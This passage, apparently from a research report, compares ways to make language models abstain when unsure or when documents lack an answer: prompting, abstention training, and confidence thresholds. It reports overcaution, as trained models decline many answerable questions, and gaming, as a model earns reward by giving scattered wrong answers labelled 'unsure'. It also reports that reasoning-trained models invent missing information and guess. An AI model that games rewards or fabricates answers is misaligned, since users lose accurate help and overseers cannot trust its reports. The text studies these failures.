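If errors carry no penalty, as in the exam, *k* is 0 and any guess is worthwhile. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, *k* is 1 and the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for *k* = 3 and 90% for *k* = 9. Someone preparing for a quiz night can accept a low threshold, but a tenant who might pay for a boiler repair that is her landlord's responsibility needs a high one.

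The rule holds only if declining does no harm. If declining does the user some harm *c*, such as the effort of reading the whole lease, answering is better when *p* exceeds (*k* − *c*)/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, raising *c* from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in every test question and telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the same rule solved for *k*. (They give a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A model with accurate confidence estimates would then suit every user. Without a stated threshold, no single model can be best for everyone unless it is always right.

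Anyone can type such a sentence into a chat, but it helps only if the model can distinguish a 60% chance of being right from a 90% chance. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can. Abstention training usually avoids this question by building one trade-off into the model, so the tenant and the quiz player get the same one.

### Teaching "I don't know" by example

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, is a simple form of abstention training. As *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes it, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers. They keep the correct answer for each question the model gets right and replace the rest with "I don't know". They then train the model to give these responses.

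The labels contain errors because a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a right answer in an unexpected format counts as ignorance. An and colleagues reduced this problem by training a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model would answer correctly. They kept only the quarter of the questions on which the classifier was most certain.

Two studies, one by An and colleagues and the other An and Xu's *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), compared R-Tuning with prompts on Llama 3 8B, without any documents. An and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, a broad set of general-knowledge questions, and An and Xu on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. Both used a score from 0 to 100 that combines how well the trained model still answers questions the original model got right with how well it declines those the original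 got wrong. The table gives the better of two prompts in each case.

| Training questions | Test questions | Better prompt | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel | Pararel | 69.3 | 79.0 |
| Pararel | TriviaQA | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Pararel | Natural Questions (web searches) | 53.0 | 43.5 |
| Pararel | SciQ (science exams) | 54.5 | 39.5 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 55.0 | 74.4 |
| TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 58.7 | 58.7 |
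| TriviaQA | SciQ | 28.0 | 63.5 |
| TriviaQA | SimpleQA (hard facts) | 23.8 | 25.4 |

Training beat prompting on the kind of question the model had trained on, but the advantage didn't reliably carry over to other kinds. After training on Pararel, the model became far too cautious on other questions, and the share of TriviaQA questions it answered correctly fell from 68% to 26%. The broader TriviaQA training did better, although its large lead over prompting on science questions is partly due to weak prompts. An and Xu reached 54.5 on the same set with a prompt that included examples of refusals.

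An and Xu's own method carried over better to new sets of questions. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model gives ten answers, each marked "sure" or "unsure", and a program groups those that mean the same thing. "Sure" earns a reward if at least five of the ten agree, and "unsure" earns one if fewer do. A correct answer earns a further reward. This model too had trained only on Pararel, but it scored 70.8 on TriviaQA and beat both prompts on all four sets of questions.

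When An and Xu removed the reward for correctness in a test with another model, that model ended up abstaining on almost everything, because it could earn the full reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

### Rewarding the right refusals

These methods train a model to decline questions it can't answer from memory, but the tenant wants it to decline when her lease doesn't contain the answer. Trust-Align, from 2025, comes closer by using preference training on pairs in which the better reply answers from the retrieved documents if they contain the answer and declines if they don't.

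TruthRL, another method from 2025, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the break-even rule with *k* = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, which is a low threshold for a question about eviction.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, wanted a model to say what information was missing as well as to abstain. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and trained it on about 4,600 worked examples that a larger model had written. When a question in these examples had no answer, the reply said so and named the missing information. Liang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with these rewards:

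| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | none possible | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the reply correctly names what is missing |

Abstain-R1 penalizes "I don't know" more than a wrong answer when a question is answerable, so a model that is certain an answer exists should guess, however little it knows. The model learns to abstain when information is missing, but not when it doesn't know the answer. That suits the boiler question, because the answer depends on what the lease contains.

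The rewards also determine how likely it must be that information is missing before the model should abstain. Suppose the model would answer correctly half the time if the question were answerable, and would name the missing information 80% of the time if it were not. If *a* is the chance that the question is answerable, answering earns 0.5*a* on average, while abstaining earns −*a* + 0.86(1 − *a*). Abstaining earns more only when *a* is below about 36%, so the model should abstain only when the chance that the question has no answer is above about 64%.

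On Liang and colleagues' own test, training raised correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%. Over-abstention rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions improved. But prompting alone produced most of the gain in abstention. With five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model correctly abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions, with over-abstention of 23.2%.

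The trained model was still better on both counts. These figures give a *d′*, which measures how well a model separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, of about 1.0 with the examples and 1.3 with training. Qwen2.5-32B, a model ten times larger, reached about 1.4 with neither examples nor training. The small model also abstained and correctly named what was missing on 55% of the unanswerable questions after training, against 44% with the examples and under 1% with the ordinary prompt.

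This test used questions from the same collections as the training. The improvement was much smaller on Abstain-QA, which the training did not include. Correct abstention rose from 30% to 40%, and over-abstention rose from 15% to 17%.

Liang and colleagues also tried removing the penalty for declining an answerable question from the reward. Correct abstention rose to 82%, but over-abstention rose to 36%. The model declined more often but was no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as *d′* stayed at about 1.3.

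### One small model, told and trained

In the most direct comparison, Thakur and colleagues ran five versions of two small Qwen2.5 models on their *Minecraft* test. Abstain-R1 is meant to be used with its own prompt template, which made the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct attempt fewer questions without getting better at choosing which to attempt. Comparing the two models under that template separates the effect of training from that of the wording. Each model received five passages from one search. The attempt rates for the two untrained models under the standard prompt are calculated from their accuracy scores, and *d′* from the other columns.

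| Model and prompt | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained, standard prompt | 35.7% | about 98% | 1.6 |
| 3B, untrained, Abstain-R1's template | 75.7% | 75.9% | 1.4 |
| 3B, Abstain-R1 training and template | 87.7% | 73.1% | 1.8 |
| 3B, Trust-Align training, standard prompt | 89.3% | 43.6% | 1.1 |
| 7B, untrained, standard prompt | 57.0% | about 96% | 1.9 |
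| 7B, Trust-Align training, standard prompt | 89.7% | 42.7% | 1.1 |

Abstain-R1's training and prompt template together raised correct abstention by 52 percentage points, and the template alone accounted for 40 of them. Comparing the trained model with its untrained parent under the standard prompt would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of training.

The trained model gained the remaining 12 points while attempting only about 3 points fewer of the answerable questions than the untrained model with the same template. The rise in *d′* from 1.4 to 1.8 is probably not due to chance. The difference between the trained model's *d′* and the untrained model's under the standard prompt is too small to be sure of, so training may only have made up for the drop caused by the template. Abstain-R1 also got fewer answerable questions right overall than its parent did under the standard prompt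 (44.9% against 49.1%), because it declined so many of them.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that training moves models along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering, not beyond it. They judge this against the best combination of the two that any of their other models achieved. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, matched Abstain-R1's rate of correct abstention while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions. That is a demanding standard for Abstain-R1, which has 3 billion parameters. The comparison shows that someone free to choose any model gains nothing by choosing Abstain-R1, but training may still have improved the small model.

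Trust-Align's results are worse. Both versions abstained correctly on about 89% of the unanswerable questions, but they attempted only about 43% of the answerable ones, and their accuracy fell by more than half. The questions they declined were not especially hard, since the untrained 7B model scored 52% on those its trained version declined, not far below its 58% overall. On the questions they did attempt, the trained models were about as accurate as the untrained ones, so abstaining more often did little to make their answers more accurate.

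None of the trained models was tested in the setting it was made for. Trust-Align was trained to decline whenever the documents do not state the answer, but this benchmark also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents. Thakur and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a test of how well the methods transfer to a different setting.

That caveat explains only part of Trust-Align's over-abstention. The search missed the source of the answer for only 9% of the answerable questions, so a model that relied only on the passages would have had good reason to decline only about that many. Trust-Align's models declined about 57%. The unfamiliar prompt or subject may account for much of the rest, and the models could do far better on documents like those they were trained on. But people upload documents as varied as leases, medical letters and meeting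 minutes, and a model's maker can't train on every kind.

### Training that makes models guess

Developers now train many models to reason at length, often by rewarding them for reaching answers that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training is meant to improve. In those subjects, the models often invented the missing information and continued.

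Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tulu-3 saved after each training stage to find where the change occurs. Imitating sample replies and learning from preference pairs generally increased abstention. But the imitation stage sharply reduced abstention on questions whose accompanying text lacked a necessary detail, possibly because the sample replies included few such cases. These questions are the closest to the tenant's boiler question. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, reduced abstention overall.

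Liang and colleagues produced a more extreme case by training a model only on answerable questions. It correctly answered 67.5% of the answerable questions, compared with 48.8% for the original model, but abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies this result, though the effect is exaggerated here because the reward penalized "I don't know" instead of giving it zero.

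A model that abstains less may still be able to detect missing information just as well. Liang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. R1 abstained less on both unanswerable questions (52% against 58%) and answerable ones (8.5% against 10.9%), but it distinguished between the two about as well as V3 did (*d′* is about 1.4 for both). If that holds more widely, an instruction can restore some of the caution, which would explain why Kirichenko and colleagues' system prompt also worked on reasoning models.

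Reasoning training may also reduce abstention less when the model has documents to read. In Thakur and colleagues' experiments, switching on a model's reasoning made it abstain much less when it had no passages. With passages, abstention fell by an average of 0.9 percentage points across 13 models, which is indistinguishable from zero. These experiments changed a setting, not the weights, so they don't test reasoning training directly. But they cover newer models than the ones Kirichenko and colleagues tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

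### The default that the maker chooses

Two models from the same company can differ widely in how often they guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of research by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%.

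If only right answers count, o4-mini beats the newer model by two points. With a penalty of *k* for each error, o4-mini scores 24 − 75*k* and the newer model scores 22 − 26*k*, so the newer model scores higher once *k* exceeds about 0.04. The newer model is therefore the better choice for anyone for whom a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

o4-mini guessed on 99% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed on 33%. The two models were right about equally often, so ability alone is unlikely to explain the gap. It more likely reflects how OpenAI weighed wrong answers against abstentions when it trained each model.

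OpenAI's figures are for questions asked without documents, and a model that abstains when answering from memory doesn't necessarily abstain when answering from a text. In Thakur and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 6% of the unanswerable questions without passages and 83% with them. Qwen3 30B went from 49% to 45%. A tenant who compared the two models without giving them documents would have picked Qwen, even though Gemma would have been much more likely to abstain if she asked about the boiler and her lease didn't cover it.

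## What does a confidence threshold offer that an instruction cannot?

With a confidence threshold, a separate program decides when to decline, instead of the model. The model answers every question, the program scores each answer, and the user sees the answer only if its score reaches a cut-off. This method is called *selective prediction*. Whoever runs the program can move the cut-off without retraining the model or rewording a prompt.

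### A score and a cut-off

The idea is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that the best rule for a pattern-recognition system is to decline a case when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. This is a more general form of the break-even rule.

People often can't put a number on how bad it is to decline a question. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, considered two alternatives, which are to fix the highest acceptable risk and answer as many questions as possible, or to fix the share of questions answered and minimise the risk. They proved that both lead to the same strategy as Chow's rule, which is to rank cases by expected loss and answer those below a cut-off. A tenant who can't say how bad a wrong answer would be could still ask that no more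 than 5% of the answers be wrong.

All this assumes that the system's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as they always do in practice. But a threshold can work with quite poor estimates, because the confidence score only has to put answers in the right order (Geifman and El-Yaniv, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when its confidence score is 99%, and half the time when the score is 90%. The model is badly overconfident, but a cut-off between 90% and 99% still separates its better answers from its worse ones.

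Lowering the cut-off step by step traces a *risk–coverage curve*, which plots the error rate among the answers given against the share of questions answered. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If the 50 highest-scoring answers include 1 error and the top 80 include 8, the risk is 2% at 50% coverage, 10% at 80% and 20% at full coverage. An uninformative score would give a flat line at 20%. A model that declines questions without an adjustable cut-off gives only one point on this graph.

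### From labelled examples to a bound

A cut-off that produced few errors on past questions may just have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. Someone first collects questions with known answers, lets the model answer them and marks each answer right or wrong. For a given cut-off, the program counts the answers that pass, *m*, and the errors among them, *k*. It then finds the error rate *b* at which *k* or fewer errors would have been a rare piece of luck, with probability *δ*:

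Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*m*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*m* − *j*) = *δ*,

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers out of *m*. The true risk is then below *b*, except with probability *δ*.

If no answer is wrong, the equation becomes (1 − *b*)^*m* = *δ*. With *δ* at 5%, a bound of 5% requires 59 answers without an error. An observed error rate of 5% gives a bound of about 10% if it comes from 5 errors in 100 answers, and about 6% if it comes from 50 errors in 1,000.

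Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen cut-off looks good only by chance, so the method divides *δ* among the cut-offs it tries (at most 13 for 5,000 examples). Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on an image classifier that misclassified about 6.5% of pictures. They used about 5,000 labelled pictures, set *δ* to 0.1% and asked for a risk of at most 1%. On new pictures, the system answered 79% of the time and was wrong on 0.9% of its answers.

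*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same method to language models. It measures the error rate at each level of uncertainty, adds a margin for chance, and chooses the most permissive cut-off that still meets the target. The bound doesn't depend on the quality of the uncertainty score. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the accuracy of confidence values and the risk of a chosen threshold as separate statistical questions. A poor score reduces coverage, because the program must withhold more answers to reach the same risk.

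This arithmetic also works for an instruction. If a model told to use only the lease gives 59 answers and a checker finds every one supported, the same 5% bound holds for that model and that wording. But a threshold is easier to adjust when the bound is too high. The program can move the cut-off until the bound meets the target, whereas someone has to reword an instruction and test it again without knowing whether the change will help.

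### Removing single claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims from an answer rather than withholding all of it, so a summary with one doubtful claim out of 30 can keep the other 29. A model splits the answer into claims, a scoring method rates each one, and a program drops those that score below a cut-off. A model then joins the remaining claims into a new text.

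*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method based on ranking a new case among old ones, sets the cut-off. People first mark every claim in a set of sample answers as true or false. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims, so an answer with a confidently stated falsehood needs a high one. It then sorts these cut-offs from low to high. With 50 sample answers and a target of 90%, it takes the 46th, because 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46.

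This choice works because, if a new answer comes from the same source as the 50 samples, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among theirs. The chance that it falls no higher than the 46th of their cut-offs is 46/51, or just over 90%. If it does, every claim left in the new answer is true.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4 without giving it documents. About a quarter of its short biographies were free of false claims. The method raised this to about 80% while keeping roughly half of the claims. On questions from web searches, it removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. The best practical score was how often each claim came back when the program asked GPT-4 the same question five more times.

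Small samples limit what the method can guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies it to answers that combine several retrieved passages, using 30 examples to set the cut-off, with targets of up to 95%. At 95%, the rule bases the cut-off on the worst of the 30 examples, so that one example determines how much the program removes from every later answer. For a target above 30/31, or about 97%, the program would have to remove everything.

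An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, 2026) gave both the model and the scoring method a reference text, which is closer to the tenant's case. They found that high targets often left answers empty or too thin to be useful. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it. "Your tenancy ends on 1 August 2026" might become "your tenancy ends in summer 2026", which is more likely to be true but doesn't tell the tenant which day to book a removal van.

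### Tomorrow's questions must resemble yesterday's

These bounds assume that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv require independent draws from one distribution. Conformal methods need only *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. Both conditions fail if an assistant calibrated on leases starts answering questions about medical letters. They can also fail when the assistant's provider switches to a new model.

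To test how much this matters, Chen and colleagues set cut-offs for Qwen3-4B's answers using either sample answers from the same model or older ones written by GPT-4. With the GPT-4 samples, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially a high one, and it fell furthest on mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target, but only by removing many more true claims.

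The researchers then replaced some of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Adding at least as many false claims to the sample answers restored the guarantee, but far more answers ended up empty. Someone running such a system would have to know in advance how often the model will make plausible false claims.

Even when the assumption holds, the promise applies only to the average error rate across answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers about leases with an error rate of 5%. Ninety concern clauses in the lease, and 2 of these are wrong. The other ten concern matters the lease doesn't mention, and 3 of these are wrong. A tenant who asks about her boiler, which her lease doesn't mention, faces a 30% risk of a wrong answer, but she can't tell this from the overall figure.

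### Answering better or declining better?

Zhang and colleagues compared thresholds with abstention training at equal coverage and split the risk into its causes. Let *e* be the share of questions that the original model gets wrong when it answers everything, and *c* the coverage after abstention. Then

risk = *e*/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

*A* is *answering ability*, the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of answers given. *D* is *distinguishing ability*, the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

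Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, and doesn't change the rest, so 16 of the remaining 70 answers are wrong, a risk of 23%. In the formula, *e* is 0.4, *c* is 0.7, *A* is 0 and *D* is 24/30, or 0.8, so the risk is 0.571 − 0 − 0.343 = 0.229. If training had also corrected 7 of the remaining wrong answers, the risk would fall to 13% (9 errors in 70 answers), although the model would be no better at choosing when to decline.

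Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of general-knowledge questions, without giving them any documents. They compared TruthRL, a training method that rewards abstention more than errors, with confidence thresholds applied to the same models before that training. They scored confidence in three ways. The first was the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. For the second, they asked the model whether its answer was true. For the third, *semantic entropy*, they generated ten more answers to the same question, grouped those that meant the same, and gave a high score when most fell into one group.

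TruthRL's distinguishing ability averaged 84.3%. The thresholds reached 59.5% with word probabilities, 74.8% with the model's self-evaluation and 84.6% with semantic entropy. So a threshold on semantic entropy worked about as well as training for selecting which questions to decline. TruthRL still had a lower risk because training also improved its answers, whereas a threshold can't change them. Its answering ability averaged 5.1 points.

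This suggests training a model only to be accurate and leaving abstention to a threshold. Zhang and colleagues compared this combination with three training methods: TruthRL; R-Tuning, which teaches by example; and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. They applied the threshold to a score from a *probe*, a classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The table gives the average risk at each trained model's own coverage.

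| Training method | Risk after abstention training | Risk with threshold, original model | Risk with threshold, model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Even without any training, a threshold beat two of the three training methods. It came close to the third, TruthRL, only when paired with a more accurate model. This combination had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards. Its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, and it did slightly worse on the other two models. The result supports thresholds mainly because they did about as well as the best training method while keeping coverage adjustable.

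Training offered much less control. By the break-even rule, raising TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the minimum confidence at which the model answers from 25% to 75%, but in eight of nine tests, coverage moved by less than five percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues set the reward to −1, the same as for an error, the models answered nearly everything, and coverage was abruptly lower at −0.9. Adding a threshold to a trained model can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model never wrote.

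The table doesn't show that the probe was trained on thousands of questions with known answers and needs access to the model's internal activity. Semantic entropy doesn't need known answers, but the model has to write several answers to each question. For the tenant, it also matters that Zhang and colleagues didn't test an instruction as an alternative and that they scored answers by whether they were true, not by whether a document supported them.

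### Confident about what?

A model can be confident that an answer is true without having found it in the document. A threshold built to catch false answers could therefore let through the general rule of two months' notice, which isn't in the tenant's agreement, and block the outdated end date that the agreement states.

To control the share of ungrounded answers, people have to label the sample answers by whether the document supports them. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) states formally, for answers based on networks of facts, that a support score gives abstention a clear meaning in terms of risk only after someone has calibrated it against the event of interest. The statistics work as before with the new labels, because Mohri and Hashimoto's proof holds for any reference text, such as a lease, and any consistent test of whether the text entails a claim.

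The score should also change, so that it measures groundedness by comparing the answer with the document. Repeating the question only shows whether the model is consistent, and a model can consistently answer from memory.

### Gates that check for support

One such check, made before the model answers, is whether the context is sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains the information needed for a plausible, definitive answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer need not be true, so a tenancy agreement with an outdated end date is still sufficient for a question about when the tenancy ends. A context with contradictory information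 can be insufficient, as it would be if an agreement and a letter gave different notice periods without showing which applies.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the context was sufficient in 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, and it was right 93% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that it passed 4 of 53 insufficient contexts and rejected 4 of 62 sufficient ones. That gives a *d′* of about 3.0, close to the 3.1 that GPT-5 achieved on the Japanese questions in *LIT-RAGBench* with only an instruction. The two tests used different questions, so these figures don't show which method is better, but they give no reason to think that an outside judge is much better at this than a good model told to check for itself.

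Withholding every answer when the context was judged insufficient would have lost many correct answers, because the models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues therefore combined this judgment with the model's confidence in its answer. They trained a simple formula on both signals to predict errors and set a threshold on the result. On one set of questions, this raised Gemma 27B's accuracy by more than ten points over using confidence alone, when the system answered only the questions it was surest of. On another set, adding the judgment did not improve the same model's results.

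The strict gate that Joren and colleagues rejected may be better for someone who wants only grounded answers. Many of the correct answers it would have blocked are ones that a context-only instruction is supposed to exclude, because they came from the model's own knowledge or from a lucky guess between two options.

A sufficiency gate has a different weakness, since it checks the question and the document but not the answer. If the agreement specifies one month and the model replies "two months", the context is sufficient and the answer passes. Catching a silent override requires comparing the answer with the text, as entailment checkers do. Chen and colleagues found that a checker with 184 million parameters rated claims at least as well as much larger language models. They estimated that each call took about a thirtieth of the computation needed by the model they compared it with.

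*SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a gate that looks for conflict as well as support. A small model compares the proposed answer with each passage and estimates how likely the passage is to support it, refute it or leave it open. The program combines these estimates into a verdict on the answer and a score,

*s* = *P*(supported) − *βu*,

where *u* grows when the passages disagree or cover too little, and *β* sets how much that counts. The user sees the answer only if the verdict is "supported" and *s* reaches the threshold. If the tenant's assistant proposed "one month", the agreement would support it and the landlord's letter would refute it, which should lower the score. Unlike the memory checks in GRAB-RAG, this gate has no reason to block an unusual but genuine concession.

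### An instruction against a gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain, an external gate, and a combination that blocked an answer if either one triggered abstention. Ten of the 50 test questions could be answered from the supplied text. For the other 40, the text was empty or irrelevant, lacked the answer, contained two contradictory sources, or came with pressure to answer confidently.

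The gate used three signals between 0 and 1. *A* was the level of agreement among three answers to the same question, *P* the overlap between answers to the question and to a rephrased version, and *C* the share of the answer's main words that appeared in the supplied text. It blocked an answer when

1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 > 0.55.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

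| | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined, of 40 | 21 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Wrongly declined, of 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gate let through answers to seven of the ten questions whose sources contradicted each other. For these, the model picked one source and stuck to it, so its answers were consistent and used words from the text. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for such answers are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26. An answer with all three would score 0.54 and just pass, although only about a quarter of its main words came from the text.

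Hintsanen concludes that neither mechanism was sufficient alone, but the results favour the instruction more than this conclusion suggests. Adding the confidence threshold changed no overall result for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and prevented one error in 50 for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The instruction's only fault in the two better models was a single wrongly declined question. With ten answerable questions, one such case raises the rate of wrongly declined questions from 0% to 10%.

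The gate blocked all 100 answers in a further test that used 100 questions and no text at all, while the instruction made GPT-3.5-turbo decline only 62. But *C* is zero by definition when there is no text, which brings every answer closer to the cut-off, and a program that only checked whether the user had supplied a document would have done equally well. The combination of gate and instruction also let through two of GPT-4o-mini's answers, although the instruction alone had let through none. Since the combination blocks any answer that either part would block, the difference must be due to chance variation between runs.

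This gate was weak because it matched words instead of checking meaning, and Hintsanen did not calibrate its cut-off on labelled answers. The study reports results for only one cut-off, so it doesn't test the main advantage of a threshold. The combined version also needed about 22 model calls per question. The study does show that a gate isn't automatically safer than an instruction, and that a gate without a check for conflict misses the same contradictions that models leave out unless asked.

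### Control, guarantees and who can have them

| | Instruction | Abstention training | Threshold outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over coverage | Indirect, by rewording | Mostly fixed after training | Direct, by moving the cut-off |
| Guarantee | None by itself; labelled tests can bound the risk of one wording | None by itself; labelled tests can bound the risk of one trained model | Can meet a chosen risk if new questions resemble the labelled ones |
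| Data needed | None | Usually thousands of examples | Dozens to thousands of labelled answers |
| Access needed | A chat window | The model's weights | A score for every answer, and a program that can withhold it |
| Who can apply it | Anyone | The model's maker, or a specialist with an open-weight model | Whoever builds the product |

The table ranks the three by what they make possible, not by how many ungrounded claims they prevent, because no experiment described here compares all three on questions about documents at equal coverage.

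A user can write a threshold into the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for test questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the wording "Answer only if your probability of being correct is greater than", followed by a number. The tenant would have to change this to ask for the probability that her agreement supports the answer, rather than the probability that the answer is correct. Nobody has checked whether "0.90" produces fewer errors than "0.75" on her questions.

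She could imitate a consistency score by asking the same question in several new chats. This would expose answers that the model makes up afresh each time, but not an answer it repeats from memory or one it always takes from the agreement while ignoring the letter.

The tenant could not practically get the statistical bound herself. To bound her risk below 5%, she would need at least 59 answers about her lease, each checked against the text and none of them wrong, and by then she would know the lease very well. The letting agency that runs the assistant could collect questions from hundreds of tenants, pay someone to mark whether the lease supports each answer, and set a threshold on an entailment score. The resulting bound would apply to the agency's tenants on average. If few of them had uploaded a private letter that changes their notice period, the bound would be a poor guide to the risk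 for a tenant who had.

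## What do people leave out when they tell a computer what to do?

The tenant can't retrain a model or set a threshold. She can only type an instruction, and even a model that follows instructions perfectly can follow only what she includes. Researchers were studying what people leave out of their instructions to computers decades before language models existed.

Researchers call this kind of work *end-user programming*, which means programming, in any notation, by people who do it for another goal rather than as a profession. A teacher who sets up a spreadsheet to add up grades is doing it, and so is a homeowner who programs the heating. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) cites a forecast that by 2012 over 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work, compared with under 3 million professional programmers. The paper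 defines a program as a collection of specifications that can take varying inputs and that a computer can carry out. The tenant's sentence fits that definition because it should apply to every question she asks afterwards, including ones she hasn't thought of yet.

Professional programmers usually write programs for other people, so they have to find out what those people want and record it. Someone who programs for herself can keep her requirements in her head, and Ko and colleagues point out that she may not be conscious of them. She often discovers them only as she works. The tenant may not realise that she wanted warnings about changes in the law until the end date in her agreement has misled her.

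On this account, whether someone is an end-user programmer depends on whom the program is for, not on the author's training. An employee of the letting agency who writes one line of instructions for all its tenants is doing something closer to professional programming, even if he has never programmed before. He has to plan for a much wider range of questions than the tenant does.

### Instructions for a new clerk

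Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, asked 14 college students who were unfamiliar with computers to imagine that they were file clerks in a personnel office. For each of six problems, they had to write step-by-step directions that someone else, such as a new clerk, could follow. An easy problem was to list the photographers with a superior rating, which took only one file. The hardest was to make a single list of everyone who met either of two descriptions, using details from three files.

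The students thought the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation, and they started typing almost at once. On each of the two easiest problems, the 14 students together left out just one necessary action. On the hardest, they left out 54, or almost four per student. On a much simpler problem about wages, they still left out 17. Most of these were obvious steps, such as looking up the hourly pay or multiplying it by the hours worked.

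The students often wrote what to do if a condition was true, but they never wrote an "else", the instruction for what to do if it is false. They also never included a check for problems such as a missing record.

These gaps might not have confused a new clerk. Miller showed about two dozen other people a fragment with two steps: see whether a person is over 50, and write down the name. When asked what the clerk should do if the person was not over 50, almost everyone said that "of course" you go on to the next person. When Miller asked whether the instructions implied this, they typically replied that it was what one would always do. The writers had relied on sensible readers to supply the missing step, and the readers did so without noticing.

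"Use only my documents" has no "else" either. It gives no instruction for a question that the documents don't answer, so the user has to write a separate instruction to abstain. Sensible readers would disagree about what to do in this case, though the tenant may think it obvious. One would tell her only that the agreement doesn't mention the boiler. Another would add what the law normally requires of landlords, since she presumably wants her boiler repaired.

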